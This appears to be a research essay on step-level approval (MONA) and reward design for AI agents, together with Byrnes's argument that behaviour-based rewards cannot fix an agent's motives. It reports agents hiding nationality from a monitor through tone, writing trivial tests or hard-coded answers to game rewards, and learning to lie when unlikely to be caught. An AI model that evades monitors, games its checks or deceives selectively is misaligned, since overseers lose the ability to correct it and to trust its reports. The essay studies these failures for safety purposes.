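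At step $i$, the agent is in situation $s_i$ and takes action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma\,r(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})+\gamma^2 r(s_{i+2},a_{i+2})+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r(s_T,a_T)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can reduce the weight of distant rewards. MONA favours the action that maximises

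$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is any reward the step earns immediately and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the method's developers, said that $r^I$ is often zero in the middle of a task, which leaves only the approval.

Suppose the bus agent must build a cost model, and its final reward depends on how good its recommendation looks under that model. It could build a fair model, which gets an approval of 0.8 now and leads to a reward of 0.5 later. Or it could build one that makes any recommendation look good, which gets 0.6 now and 1.0 later. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 1.3 for the fair model and 1.6 for the flattering one, so it reinforces the flattering model. MONA uses only the approval, so it reinforces the fair one. The overseer doesn't have to notice the trick, as long as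 the flattering model gets slightly lower approval than the fair one. If it got higher approval, MONA would reinforce it too.

Approval also differs from a correctness label. An overseer could reject a search for the price of buses in 1990 as a waste of time, even if it contains no error. More importantly, MONA uses each score only to train the step that received it. With ordinary process reward, an early step can also be rewarded for raising the scores of later steps, which Lindner told Filan is what "process supervision" now usually means.

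The overseer must also judge a step without seeing where it leads. That rules out Monte Carlo labels, which depend on how the task turns out.

### Hidden messages in loan applications

The clearest test of MONA used invented loan applications. Farquhar and colleagues wanted an agent to decide on loans without considering nationality, but they built the data so that every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did. The agent could instead check whether income exceeded expenses, which gave the right answer 70% of the time.

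The agent, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked in two steps. It first wrote a summary of the application, and a frozen copy of the same model deducted up to one point if the summary alluded to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary, and earned +1 for a right decision or −1 for a wrong one. Without nationality, the best possible average for the decision was

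$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The researchers trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, using the same rewards. Both kinds learned to avoid the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002. The ordinary agents still scored well above 0.4, but their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, so they must have been passing nationality through the summary. They did this partly through tone, describing a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their performance.

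This is good evidence that cutting the link to later rewards can prevent a trick that the overseer fails to notice, but weaker evidence about approval. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. Approval mattered more in a simple grid game from the same paper, where agents without it could learn the task only if their training took into account rewards several steps ahead.

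Another test based approval on results. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Developers who want MONA's protection therefore can't simply generate approvals by trying out each step and scoring the result.

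A coding experiment is less conclusive. The agent wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote better tests, and its programs passed separate, high-quality tests more often.

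Filan asked why MONA discouraged the trivial tests, since the model judging them had instructions to reward correctness, and a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the judge probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, as a person would, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA's success may therefore have depended on the judge rewarding thoroughness, which its instructions did not require.

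Neither experiment prevents cheating within a single step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that the coding agent sometimes wrote a program with a separate hard-coded answer for every test. They discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such tricks are easier to find than plans spread over many steps. This seems right for short steps, but is less certain when a single step is a day's work.

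### Clicks, hours or days

One check of a final answer can train an agent on an attempt of any length, whereas MONA requires a separate approval for each step the agent is to learn from. Developers can save labour by judging a random sample of steps, as in the earlier version of the method that Byrnes (2023) describes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, but the agent then learns nothing directly from the steps they skip.

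However, step approval removes the need to label every thought. In Byrnes's version, the AI could think for five hours in a form nobody can read and then propose sending an email. People would judge only the proposed email. The AI would have no access to the internet or other people while thinking, so it could not act on an idea before somebody could judge it. The number of labels thus depends on how often the AI proposes something, which developers can choose.

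Suppose the bus agent works for five eight-hour days and takes one action, such as a click, every 30 seconds. The table below compares three sizes of step for 10,000 training attempts. The times per approval are assumptions, and the last column uses the earlier labour formula with 2,000 working hours a year.

| Unit of approval | Approvals per attempt | Time per approval | Overseer hours per attempt | Annotator-years for 10,000 attempts |
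|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 4,800 | 15 seconds | 20 | 100 |
| One hour-long subtask | 40 | 10 minutes | 6.7 | 33 |
| One day of work | 5 | 2 hours | 10 | 50 |

Approving each subtask instead of each click cuts the number of approvals by a factor of 120, but total labour falls only threefold because each approval takes 40 times as long. Approving each day's work instead of each subtask increases total labour, because an overseer needs more than eight times as long to reconstruct a day of research as an hour of it. Larger steps save labour only while the time per approval grows more slowly than the length of the step.

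The estimate of fifteen seconds per click is also optimistic. It may be enough for somebody who has followed the work, but a person who sees one click from the fourth day must first find out what the agent was doing. Many clicks are also neither good nor bad in themselves, since opening a spreadsheet could start a careful comparison or just waste time.

Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm in one go, and small enough for overseers to judge the whole step accurately. Lindner told Filan that, within those limits, developers should choose the largest step they can, because larger steps give the agent more room to find good strategies. For example, he suggested judging an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of judging its result after a day. No one knows how short the steps would have to be for an agent far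 more capable than people.

Developers can also keep steps short but train the agent to plan a few steps ahead. In the grid game, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Agents trained to plan further ahead tended to perform better, but they also blocked the camera more often. This adjustment doesn't reduce the number of approvals needed, and it restores some of the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

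### Delegating the approval

Even 33 annotator-years is a lot for one kind of task, so a model would do most of the approving. In the loan and coding experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash already judged the summaries and the tests, and no person approved the individual steps.

Machine approval can also take a lot of computation. A reader of the *MONA* blog post imagined training a computer-using agent on one trillion basic actions of about ten tokens each, with three models spending 10,000 tokens debating every action. The debates would take 10 quadrillion tokens, a thousand times as many as the agent would write. Rohin Shah, one of the developers, recommended steps of perhaps 100 actions instead. If the debates stayed the same length, they would then take ten times as many tokens as the agent's own work. Shah also thought that an agent at this level would not need debates, and that an ordinary human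 overseer or a single model might be enough.

He expected such an agent to work despite some bad approvals. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent was supposed to book a table. The overseer could then approve going back and clicking the booking link, so the agent would learn to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. This is plausible for mistakes that are easy to reverse, but less plausible for a wrong assumption on the first day of the bus study that affects everything after it.

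A more capable overseer can create a different problem by approving plans that it correctly expects to score well but doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer that consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the agent will do. In the loan task, some traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was favourable. Filan made a related point about human overseers, arguing that the danger comes from one who correctly expects a good score but doesn't see how the agent will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the trick has no special reason to approve it, and one who fully understands it will reject it. Lindner agreed, but thought a person thinking through the plan was unlikely to foresee the good score without also seeing the trick.

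### Step rewards for web and software agents

Most step rewards for agents don't follow MONA's rule about later rewards, but they show where developers get their labels. Web-Shepherd, a 2025 process reward model for agents that use websites, learned from roughly 40,000 step-level preference pairs, each ranking one possible action above another. At 30 seconds a pair, one person could label them all in about two months.

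Other projects avoid human step labels altogether. *PAIR* (2026) describes several ways to do this for agents that act over many turns:

- Some methods try several continuations from the same point and compare how they turn out. This takes a lot of computation, and it relies on the outcomes that MONA excludes.
- Some ask a language model to judge whether each step is correct, which reduces the human cost.
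- AgentPRM and SWEET-RL rely on a separate reward model.
- *PAIR*'s own method derives the reward from the agent's internal states, and needs neither an outside judge nor an answer key while it runs.

For software, a program can supply part of the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, includes hybrid methods that add a process reward model's step scores to the results of test cases. The tests offer some protection against a judge that approves plausible but broken code, as long as the agent doesn't write them.

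These methods are harder to apply to the work Ought had in mind. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews step rewards in mathematics, games and tool use, and concludes that their successes depend on verifiable intermediate steps. A program can check whether an agent called the right tool with valid inputs, but not whether a conversation is going in a useful direction or whether the bus study should look at battery prices before driver training. Good results on websites and code are therefore weak evidence that these methods would work for policy advice.

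### Writing the standard down

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. For the bus study, it might require the agent to use current prices, include the cost of charging stations, and state how sure it is of each estimate. An expert can write a rubric in an afternoon, and a model can apply it to millions of steps.

The judges in the MONA experiments used rubrics. In the coding task, a test scored 1 point if both its input and its expected output were right, 0.3 if only one was, and 0 if neither was. In the loan task, the judge rated a summary 0 if it didn't refer to nationality, 5 if a reader could easily infer nationality, and 10 if nationality was part of the guidance for the decision. Almost every summary from the ordinary agents got a rating near 0, even though the agents were using tone to reveal nationality. The rubric covered anything that hinted at nationality,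 but the judge looked for hints in the facts and missed the link between tone and nationality, which was visible only across applications.

Rubrics can also help when checking results gives no guidance. In the group-based training used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an agent learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes a method for search agents that adds rubric scores to the ordinary reward, so attempts with the same ordinary reward can receive different totals. If four failed attempts get rubric scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the agent can learn from the best of them.

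That method keeps its rubrics in a store and reuses them. ARCO, another method in the same survey, generates criteria for each step and updates them along with the agent during training. Unlike a fixed list, these criteria could stay relevant as the agent changes. But people would no longer write the standard, so they would need to check from time to time that the new criteria still describe what they want.

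Neither approach removes the need for expertise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate step rewards require subject knowledge and careful annotation, and that each extra component of a reward gives the model something else to exploit. A bus rubric with 30 criteria would catch more omissions than one with three, but it would also give the agent 27 more criteria to exploit for points without improving its advice.

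### How much can an overseer approve?

Byrnes accepts that step approval solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding an agent for gaining power or resources in ways that nobody notices. Apart from his wider argument about motives, he objects that it would prevent a very capable agent from achieving much. He calls this loss "potentially infinite", because an agent trained this way might be unable to do anything significant.

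One of his examples is an AI that is designing an aircraft and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. The question may be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't know that. The agent gets its reward for proposals that look good, so the overseer has to prefer this email to perhaps a million similar proposals that sound just as sensible but don't help. Doing that reliably could mean repeating much of the design work.

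Requests to gather information are especially hard for an overseer to judge. Suppose an AI is developing a laser sensor for cars and asks to buy a 225-dollar safety standard because it is uncertain about a legal limit. The purchase is useful only if the AI lacks the information, and the overseer can't see whether it does. Training rewards the most convincing explanation, so the AI would learn to propose research that seems necessary to the overseer, which may differ from what it needs.

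Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, concede part of this. Their example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They accept the loss because, outside games with perfectly defined rules, a plan nobody understands may also be a bad plan that happens to score well. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they considered limited enough to detect and correct.

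But they deny that the overseer's own ability sets the limit, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Lindner told Filan that he often thinks a student's research proposal is a great idea that he would never have had. An agent trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than its overseer, and a team of strong researchers could take it further. The agent may also explain its proposals, which would give the overseer some of the missing context but would also give the agent another way to mislead.

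The paper supports this with a proof. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that an expert could expect to get by taking over after that action. If training works perfectly, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose the expert's action and departs from it only for one with a higher expected reward. Copying the expert would never improve on the expert's performance. But the proof assumes that the approvals are accurate, and Byrnes argues that they won't be when the overseer lacks the agent's knowledge of the project.

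Lindner's example has a similar gap. A student usually wants the research to succeed, so a proposal that looks good has a fair chance of being good. Training on approval selects for agents whose proposals look good, which makes it harder for the overseer to tell which ones are good. Smaller steps and longer reviews would help, but they would take more labour.

No experiment has tested this on long, realistic work. The paper's language-model tasks had only two steps. Lindner said realistic demonstrations were the main thing the team had hoped for and not achieved, because training language models over many steps was still difficult when the project began. Filan proposed an easier test, which is to train a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement of each position as the approval, and see how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. He thought even surprising moves often make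 sense to a good player who looks about ten moves ahead. If he is right, the program should end up much stronger than its overseer. If it stays near amateur level, Byrnes's objection will be hard to dismiss, even in a game where every rule is known.

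## The case that labels and results both miss an agent's motives

An agent that tells the truth because it values honesty and one that tells the truth because somebody might check can write the same words, take the same steps and get the same results. A reward based on any of these treats the two agents alike. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give AI systems good motives, argues that nearly all reward functions share this flaw, and that more or better labels wouldn't fix it. MONA is a partial exception, because his main objection to it is that it limits what an agent can achieve.

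### An agent that never stops learning

Byrnes's argument in *Reward Function Design* (2025) concerns a type of AI that nobody has built yet. It would learn by reinforcement in roughly the way Byrnes thinks the human brain does. A world model would predict the outcome of each possible plan, and a value function would estimate how good that outcome would be. The agent would carry out plans that scored well. A reward function written by the programmers would then score what actually happened, and the agent would use that score to correct the value function.

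A standard form of this correction is

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big]$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated value of situation $s$, $r$ is the reward the agent receives, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values its situation at 2, receives no reward, and reaches a situation it values at 5. With $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the first value rises to 2.3. After many such corrections, the agent values whatever tends to come before a reward.

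An agent's motives are in the value function it uses to choose between plans. They come from the reward function but needn't match it. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score, so they never take it or learn how rewarding it would be.

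Today's language models start by imitating human text, and in mid-2025 Byrnes guessed that imitation accounted for about 99% of their competence. He therefore accepts a chatbot's friendliness as some evidence that it is benign. He would extend his argument to language models if most of their ability came to depend on reinforcement learning.

### The same reward for two motives

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions or the state of the world. A game score is behaviorist, and so is a reward model that scores a chatbot's answer. By this definition, a judge that reads a written trace is behaviorist too, because the agent writes the trace and can tailor it to please the judge. Curiosity rewards are not behaviorist, because they depend on what is new to the agent.

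Suppose (with invented figures) that an agent often has the chance to tell a useful lie. It earns 1 point for a lie that the overseer misses, loses 10 for a lie that the overseer notices, and earns nothing for the truth. The overseer would notice 95% of lies. An agent that lies at random loses an average of 9.45 points per lie, so training discourages random lying. But an agent that could tell which lies would go unnoticed would earn 5 points in every 100 chances by telling only those. Doubling the penalty to 20 points would make no difference to this agent, because the overseer never notices its lies.

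Real agents misjudge some of their chances. Let $t$ be the share of safe chances that the agent recognises, and $f$ the share of unsafe ones that it mistakes for safe. Its average gain per chance is

$$0.05\,t\times 1-0.95\,f\times 10$$

This is positive only if $f$ is less than about 1/190 of $t$. If the overseer noticed 99% of lies, the limit would be 1/990. Better oversight and harsher penalties therefore raise the accuracy the agent needs for lying to pay off, but an accurate enough agent still does better by lying selectively than by being honest. In Byrnes's terms, training rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless I can get away with it" consistently, so he expects the agent to end up with the second motive.

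The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports part of this argument, because the ordinary agents learned to pass on nationality in a way the monitor missed. But it shows only what the agents did in one narrow task, not that they had acquired a general preference for breaking rules unnoticed, which is the most important part of the argument.

Byrnes relies on analogies for that part of the argument. One objection is that training might favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with an exception. He replies that game-playing systems can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, and that a more capable agent could learn "except when I might get caught" just as easily.

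Developers could also set traps, offering the agent fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes recommends this as a check, but doubts that it would change what the agent wants. Someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad, but still likes good scones. He expects a trapped agent to get better at recognising traps in the same way. The comparison holds only if the agent has separate concepts for lying successfully and getting caught, and likes the first. This is plausible for an agent that plans well, but untested in the kind of agent he describes.

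Byrnes worked out the longer version of the argument in *Self-dialogue* (2025) by writing a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. Writing both sides was a sensible way to find mistakes in his reasoning, but it can't show how likely the outcome is.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* compares many possible motives by asking how far an agent with each motive would cause training to select that motive. An agent with an unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, could score highly because gaining influence after training would serve its goal. An honest agent might also score highly. This supports Byrnes's claim that rewards don't determine motives, but it also makes it harder to predict which motive training will select.

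### A judge learns from what people can see

Byrnes thinks that training a classifier to judge the agent doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier learns from people's labels. If an agent can fool those people, it can probably fool the classifier too. The classifier may be even easier to fool, since classifiers often give strange results on inputs unlike their training examples. Developers could penalise the agent for doing anything unfamiliar, but that would also discourage original ideas.

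Byrnes works through an example in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had suggested giving robots built-in social drives, such as pleasure at seeing people happy, but had described them in only a few phrases. Byrnes filled in a possible design:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby people are happy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain.
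2. A model learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts against the robot.
3. Developers freeze the model and use its score as part of the reward.

The design requires two models to generalise. The frozen model must score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the robot's value function must predict those scores for plans unlike any the robot has tried. Because the robot is searching for high scores, it will tend to find cases where either model is wrong. It might discover that films of happy people earn a reward, then edit the films until an odd visual texture produces an enormous score. Or it might keep people on heroin, so that they seem happy, feel no pain and thank the robot for the drug.

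These are thought experiments about Byrnes's own reconstruction of LeCun's idea. But the high-scoring nonsense in the study by Gadetsky and colleagues showed that the basic weakness is real.

### Rewarding the thought itself

If an agent's behaviour can't reveal its motive, a developer could try to reward the thought behind the behaviour. *PAIR* already derives a reward from an agent's internal states, although its purpose is to help the agent complete long tasks. To reward honesty this way, the developer would have to find the part of the agent's thinking that represents an intention to deceive. Byrnes expects the agent to learn its world model from scratch. The model would be perhaps several terabytes in size, have no labels, and keep changing as the agent learned. The next section covers whether researchers can read such structures.

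Byrnes thinks the task is possible because he believes human brains already do it. If you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased immediately, although nothing outside your head has changed. He also imagines a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and give his spouse a cup of bubble tea, without anyone ever knowing. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant to him. An agent with a behaviorist reward has no such feeling to stop it.

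Byrnes explains this with a simpler case. The brain can detect a visible spider with fairly simple built-in rules, but it can't directly detect one behind you, because you only believe it is there. If seeing a spider were unpleasant but thinking about one were not, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes suggests that a learned part of the brain detects the similarity between seeing a spider and thinking about one, and triggers the unpleasant feeling in both cases.

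### Thought assessors

Byrnes calls these learned parts "thought assessors". In people, he thinks, they take whatever thought a person is having and trigger reactions such as stress or disgust. In an AI, programmers could choose what each assessor looks for. He suggests three groups:

- Safety assessors would score whether a thought or plan involves being helpful, deceiving anyone or interfering with the agent's own learning.
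- Task assessors would score whether a plan leads to the result people want, such as a better solar cell.
- Assessors for debugging would report what a thought is about. There could be 30,000 of them, one for each word in a dictionary, and their scores would not affect the agent's choices.

The agent would need to combine the safety and task scores. Adding them is risky because a very high score could outweigh a terrible one. For example, a plan that scores 1 for honesty and 30 for usefulness would beat a plan that scores 9 for each. Byrnes would instead give each extra point less weight than the last, or require a minimum score from every safety assessor.

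The training data could come from ordinary videos in which people had marked, for instance, every moment when someone was being deceptive. As the agent watched one person deceive another, its world model would represent the deception somehow, and the honesty assessor would learn to connect that internal pattern with the label. If the same pattern later appeared in one of the agent's own plans, the assessor would respond to it. The labellers would judge only the videos, so they would never have to read the agent's internal states.

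This would greatly reduce the number of labels needed for the agent's own thoughts, because assessors trained on a fixed collection of videos could score millions of thoughts nobody has looked at. But the assessors would have to learn the right pattern, and people would have difficulty checking that they had.

### The first-person problem

Even an accurate assessor might give the agent the wrong preference. The video shows Alice deceiving Bob, so the agent might learn to dislike deception by anyone, whereas the developer wants it to dislike being deceptive itself. Byrnes would be pleased if an AI disliked being deceptive, but he would want it switched off if it disliked deception by other people, because it might try to control them.

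Labels on other people's conduct are hard to turn into preferences about an agent's own conduct, a difficulty Byrnes calls the "first-person problem". Language models largely avoid it, because pretraining teaches them to write what they have seen others write. The agent Byrnes describes would learn only facts from watching people. If it saw someone queue and come away with ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but would have no reason to queue unless it already wanted some.

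People sometimes come to want what they see others doing, as when a teenager whose friends all start wearing green lipstick wants to wear it too. Byrnes hopes that research on human social instincts will explain how this happens. Developers might also use interpretability tools to find where the agent represents itself, then connect the label to that representation. Byrnes isn't sure that either approach would work.

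Otherwise, developers would have to let the agent act and label its actions. That would give it first-person examples, but the original problem would return, because the labels would mark only the deceptions that people noticed.

### When the agent's concepts change

Byrnes's simplest version of the plan freezes the assessors once the agent has finished watching the videos. But the agent would keep learning, and its internal patterns would change. Suppose the honesty assessor had learned the pattern for telling someone a falsehood. If the agent later discovered how to mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, it might represent that differently, and the frozen assessor could give a plan to mislead someone this way a perfect score. Byrnes warns that with enough change an assessor could respond to something random. He suggests showing the agent labelled videos again from time to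 time, but doesn't know whether that would be enough.

The opposite policy, in which reward from the agent's daily work continues to update the honesty assessor, would teach the assessor that unnoticed deception is rewarded. Byrnes thinks human compassion may avoid the problems of both policies. He hypothesises that the relevant part of the brain updates only when other people are physically present. At other times, it still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't learn from what follows. This would explain why most people don't gradually become callous towards absent friends, even when they would face no consequences for treating them badly.

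A monitoring program might detect when the agent's concepts were failing, for example because the assessors were unusually uncertain or disagreed in new ways. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting this but has no good answer for what to do next. An agent that abandoned every doubtful plan might never do anything, and developers would then be tempted to make it less cautious. People could decide instead, but they would have to judge from a mass of activations. The agent could ask for clarification in words if it wanted to, but its safety would then depend on that motive being sound.

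Byrnes is less sure of these proposals than of anything else in the series of posts that contains them, and he can imagine an hour's conversation changing his mind about almost any of them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he said there was still no good solution. His account of human social instincts also needed much more work, including experiments to support what he called "armchair hypothesizing".

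### Rewards from the world

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Sutton has long argued that AI's biggest advances come from systems that learn with a lot of computing power and little built-in human knowledge (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*).

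"The Era of Experience" proposes basing an AI's rewards on measurable things in the world, such as costs, exam results or health data. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward. Byrnes (2025) quotes this plan and criticises it in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

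Byrnes reads this as two learning processes, one inside the other. In its simplest form, the agent maximises a weighted sum of signals, and a second process chooses the weights that satisfy the user:

$$\text{agent: }\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_k w_k\,g_k(t)\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{weights: }\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[u]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $g_k(t)$ is the reading of signal $k$ at time $t$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $u$ is the user's satisfaction. Suppose the reward starts at one point per 1,000 steps and one per hour of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 25, and a day with 10,000 steps and eight hours scores 18. The user complains of exhaustion, so the system raises the weight on sleep to five points per hour. The scores are now 45 and 50, so the agent encourages more rest. One complaint has changed the reward for every later day, which is why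 Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to support a lot of learning.

Byrnes replies that every reward in this system is still behaviorist. An agent rewarded for steps on a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker, one rewarded for passing a Spanish exam could bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure the user into giving good ratings. Adjusting the weights on these rewards doesn't help if every possible combination rewards something undesirable. Byrnes imagines a system with 100 signals and calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". He admits that he may have misunderstood the design.

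In a podcast, Silver said that a system told to make paperclips would change course once it noticed it was distressing people. He also said that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. His answer works for harm that people notice and can report. Byrnes worries about an agent that can hide the harm or influence the report. He accepts that the usual cycle of noticing a fault, changing the reward and training again works now and will work for some time. Neither side has evidence from an agent as capable as the ones they discuss.

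Byrnes also considered whether the reward could cover only a short period, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. He thought this might reduce the danger but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

A reader of the reply made a more practical objection, that agents that invent research results or write code that only appears to work aren't very useful, so companies may have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents. Byrnes answered that it could be enough for a person to press a reward button only once they were sure a project had succeeded, for instance when the profits had reached their bank account. A single press might reward months of work, so this would take almost no human labelling. But the agent would have learned to do whatever gets the button pressed, and its owner could make a lot of money without finding out what else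 it was willing to do. The method would also require an agent that can learn from very rare rewards, which Byrnes expects developers to build on the way to human-level AI.

### How good an overseer has to be

Rohin Shah of the MONA team challenged the argument in a comment thread. He said that AI assistants helping to oversee an agent need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is still difficult but much easier than making them perfect. He also objected that Byrnes assumed a nearly perfect deceiver and flawed overseers, when both would be AI systems with weaknesses.

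In the lying example, with a detection rate of 95%, selective lying is better for the agent than honesty only if it very rarely mistakes an unsafe chance to lie for a safe one. If the overseers improve as fast as the agent does, it may never become accurate enough at spotting safe chances, and honesty will remain its best policy throughout training. Byrnes conceded that capable assistants might stop an agent from drifting far into deception, and revised his post. He kept the narrower claim that an agent would still want to break rules if it were certain of not getting caught. An agent can learn to exploit an overseer that always misses the same kind of lie, but it learns little from a few random misses. Nobody has measured which kind of error is more likely when overseers and agents have similar ability.

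Shah also argued that each reward covers what an agent did over a limited period, currently a short one, so training should encourage only deception that increases reward within that period. Byrnes replied that a plan can cover a longer period than the training that shaped it. His ten-year-old, for example, had a 30-year career plan. A value function can similarly favour a long plan if it has learned to assign a high value to an outcome and the world model can predict a distant route to it. Still, a child's ambitions are weak evidence about a particular learning algorithm, and Shah thought the argument justified saying that bad motives might develop, but not that they certainly would.

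Another reader applied Byrnes's objection to his own remedy. If training penalises the internal signs of deception, an agent could learn to deceive without producing those signs, just as it could learn to lie without getting caught. The reader still thought a reward on thoughts would be an improvement. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that the pessimistic argument also applies to some rewards based on the agent's internal state, such as rewards for curiosity.

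Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes the company's aim of using interpretability to guide what models learn, so that they come to share human values. A developer who uses this approach to train honesty will need a way to tell whether the agent has stopped planning to deceive or has only started to represent its plans differently, and its behaviour may look the same either way.

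## Can an outsider tell what a thought means or does?

A person labelling a step of a model's reasoning could be judging whether the step is correct, whether it affected the result, or whether it reports what the model actually computed. The label can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose a user gives a model the shop problem and adds that a friend thinks the change is 28 dollars. The model accepts the friend's answer, then writes four lines of correct arithmetic that end in 28. It would have answered 28 without those steps, so they had no effect on the result, and they describe a calculation when the model copied the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports the computation that produced the answer, so this one is unfaithful even though every step is correct.

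| Question | How to test it | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | Check it against the problem, the facts and the rules of logic | A knowledgeable reader or a program |
| Did it affect the result? | Change or remove it, run the model again and compare | Access to the model and computing power |
| Does it report the computation? | Compare it with the model's internal states | Access to the activations and a way to interpret them |

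Human labels like those in PRM800K record whether a step is correct. A developer who wants to know which step to credit for a success needs to know how much each step influenced the result, and one who reads a trace to learn why an agent deleted a file relies on the trace being faithful.

### How a causal test works

To find out whether a step mattered, researchers change or remove it, rerun the model from that point, and compare the results. In the shop problem, they could delete the line that adds 12 and 10 and let the model continue. If the model now gets the wrong change, the line mattered. If it does the addition again and still reaches 28, the line made no difference to this model, even though every valid solution needs that sum.

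A model chooses its words partly at random, so one rerun proves little. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran the model 50 times from each point in a trace. They defined the importance of a step $a$, written after the text $s$, as

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the share of reruns that reach the model's original answer when they start just before the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the share when they start just after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two sentences looked equally important. One left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The other led the model to a wrong sign in the position of a point, and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, so its importance was 0.42.

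This resembles the difference between two Monte Carlo labels, except that Monte Carlo labels count correct answers. Du and colleagues mostly counted answers that matched the model's own, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what had shaped the model's behaviour.

Even 50 reruns give rough estimates. At a success rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.07 for each share and about 0.10 for the difference between two shares. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1, but a single comparison can't reliably detect a change that small. They therefore pooled neighbouring estimates and looked for places where the probability jumped and stayed at its new level.

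At 50 reruns per step, a 100-step trace needs 5,000 continuations. The 532 million steps estimated earlier for the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would need 26.6 billion. Causal tests can therefore check a sample of labels, but they require far too much computation to produce all of them.

### People predict the effects badly

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could predict the result of a causal test by reading a model's reasoning. They used 30 traces from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 primary-school arithmetic problems. For the causal test, they picked a target sentence, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and had the model write the target again with randomness switched off. Another model then scored how much the meaning had changed.

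Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions based on these tests. Each question offered four earlier sentences, and deleting exactly one of them would have changed the target. Participants also saw how the changed version began. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical education nor more time on a question made a significant difference.

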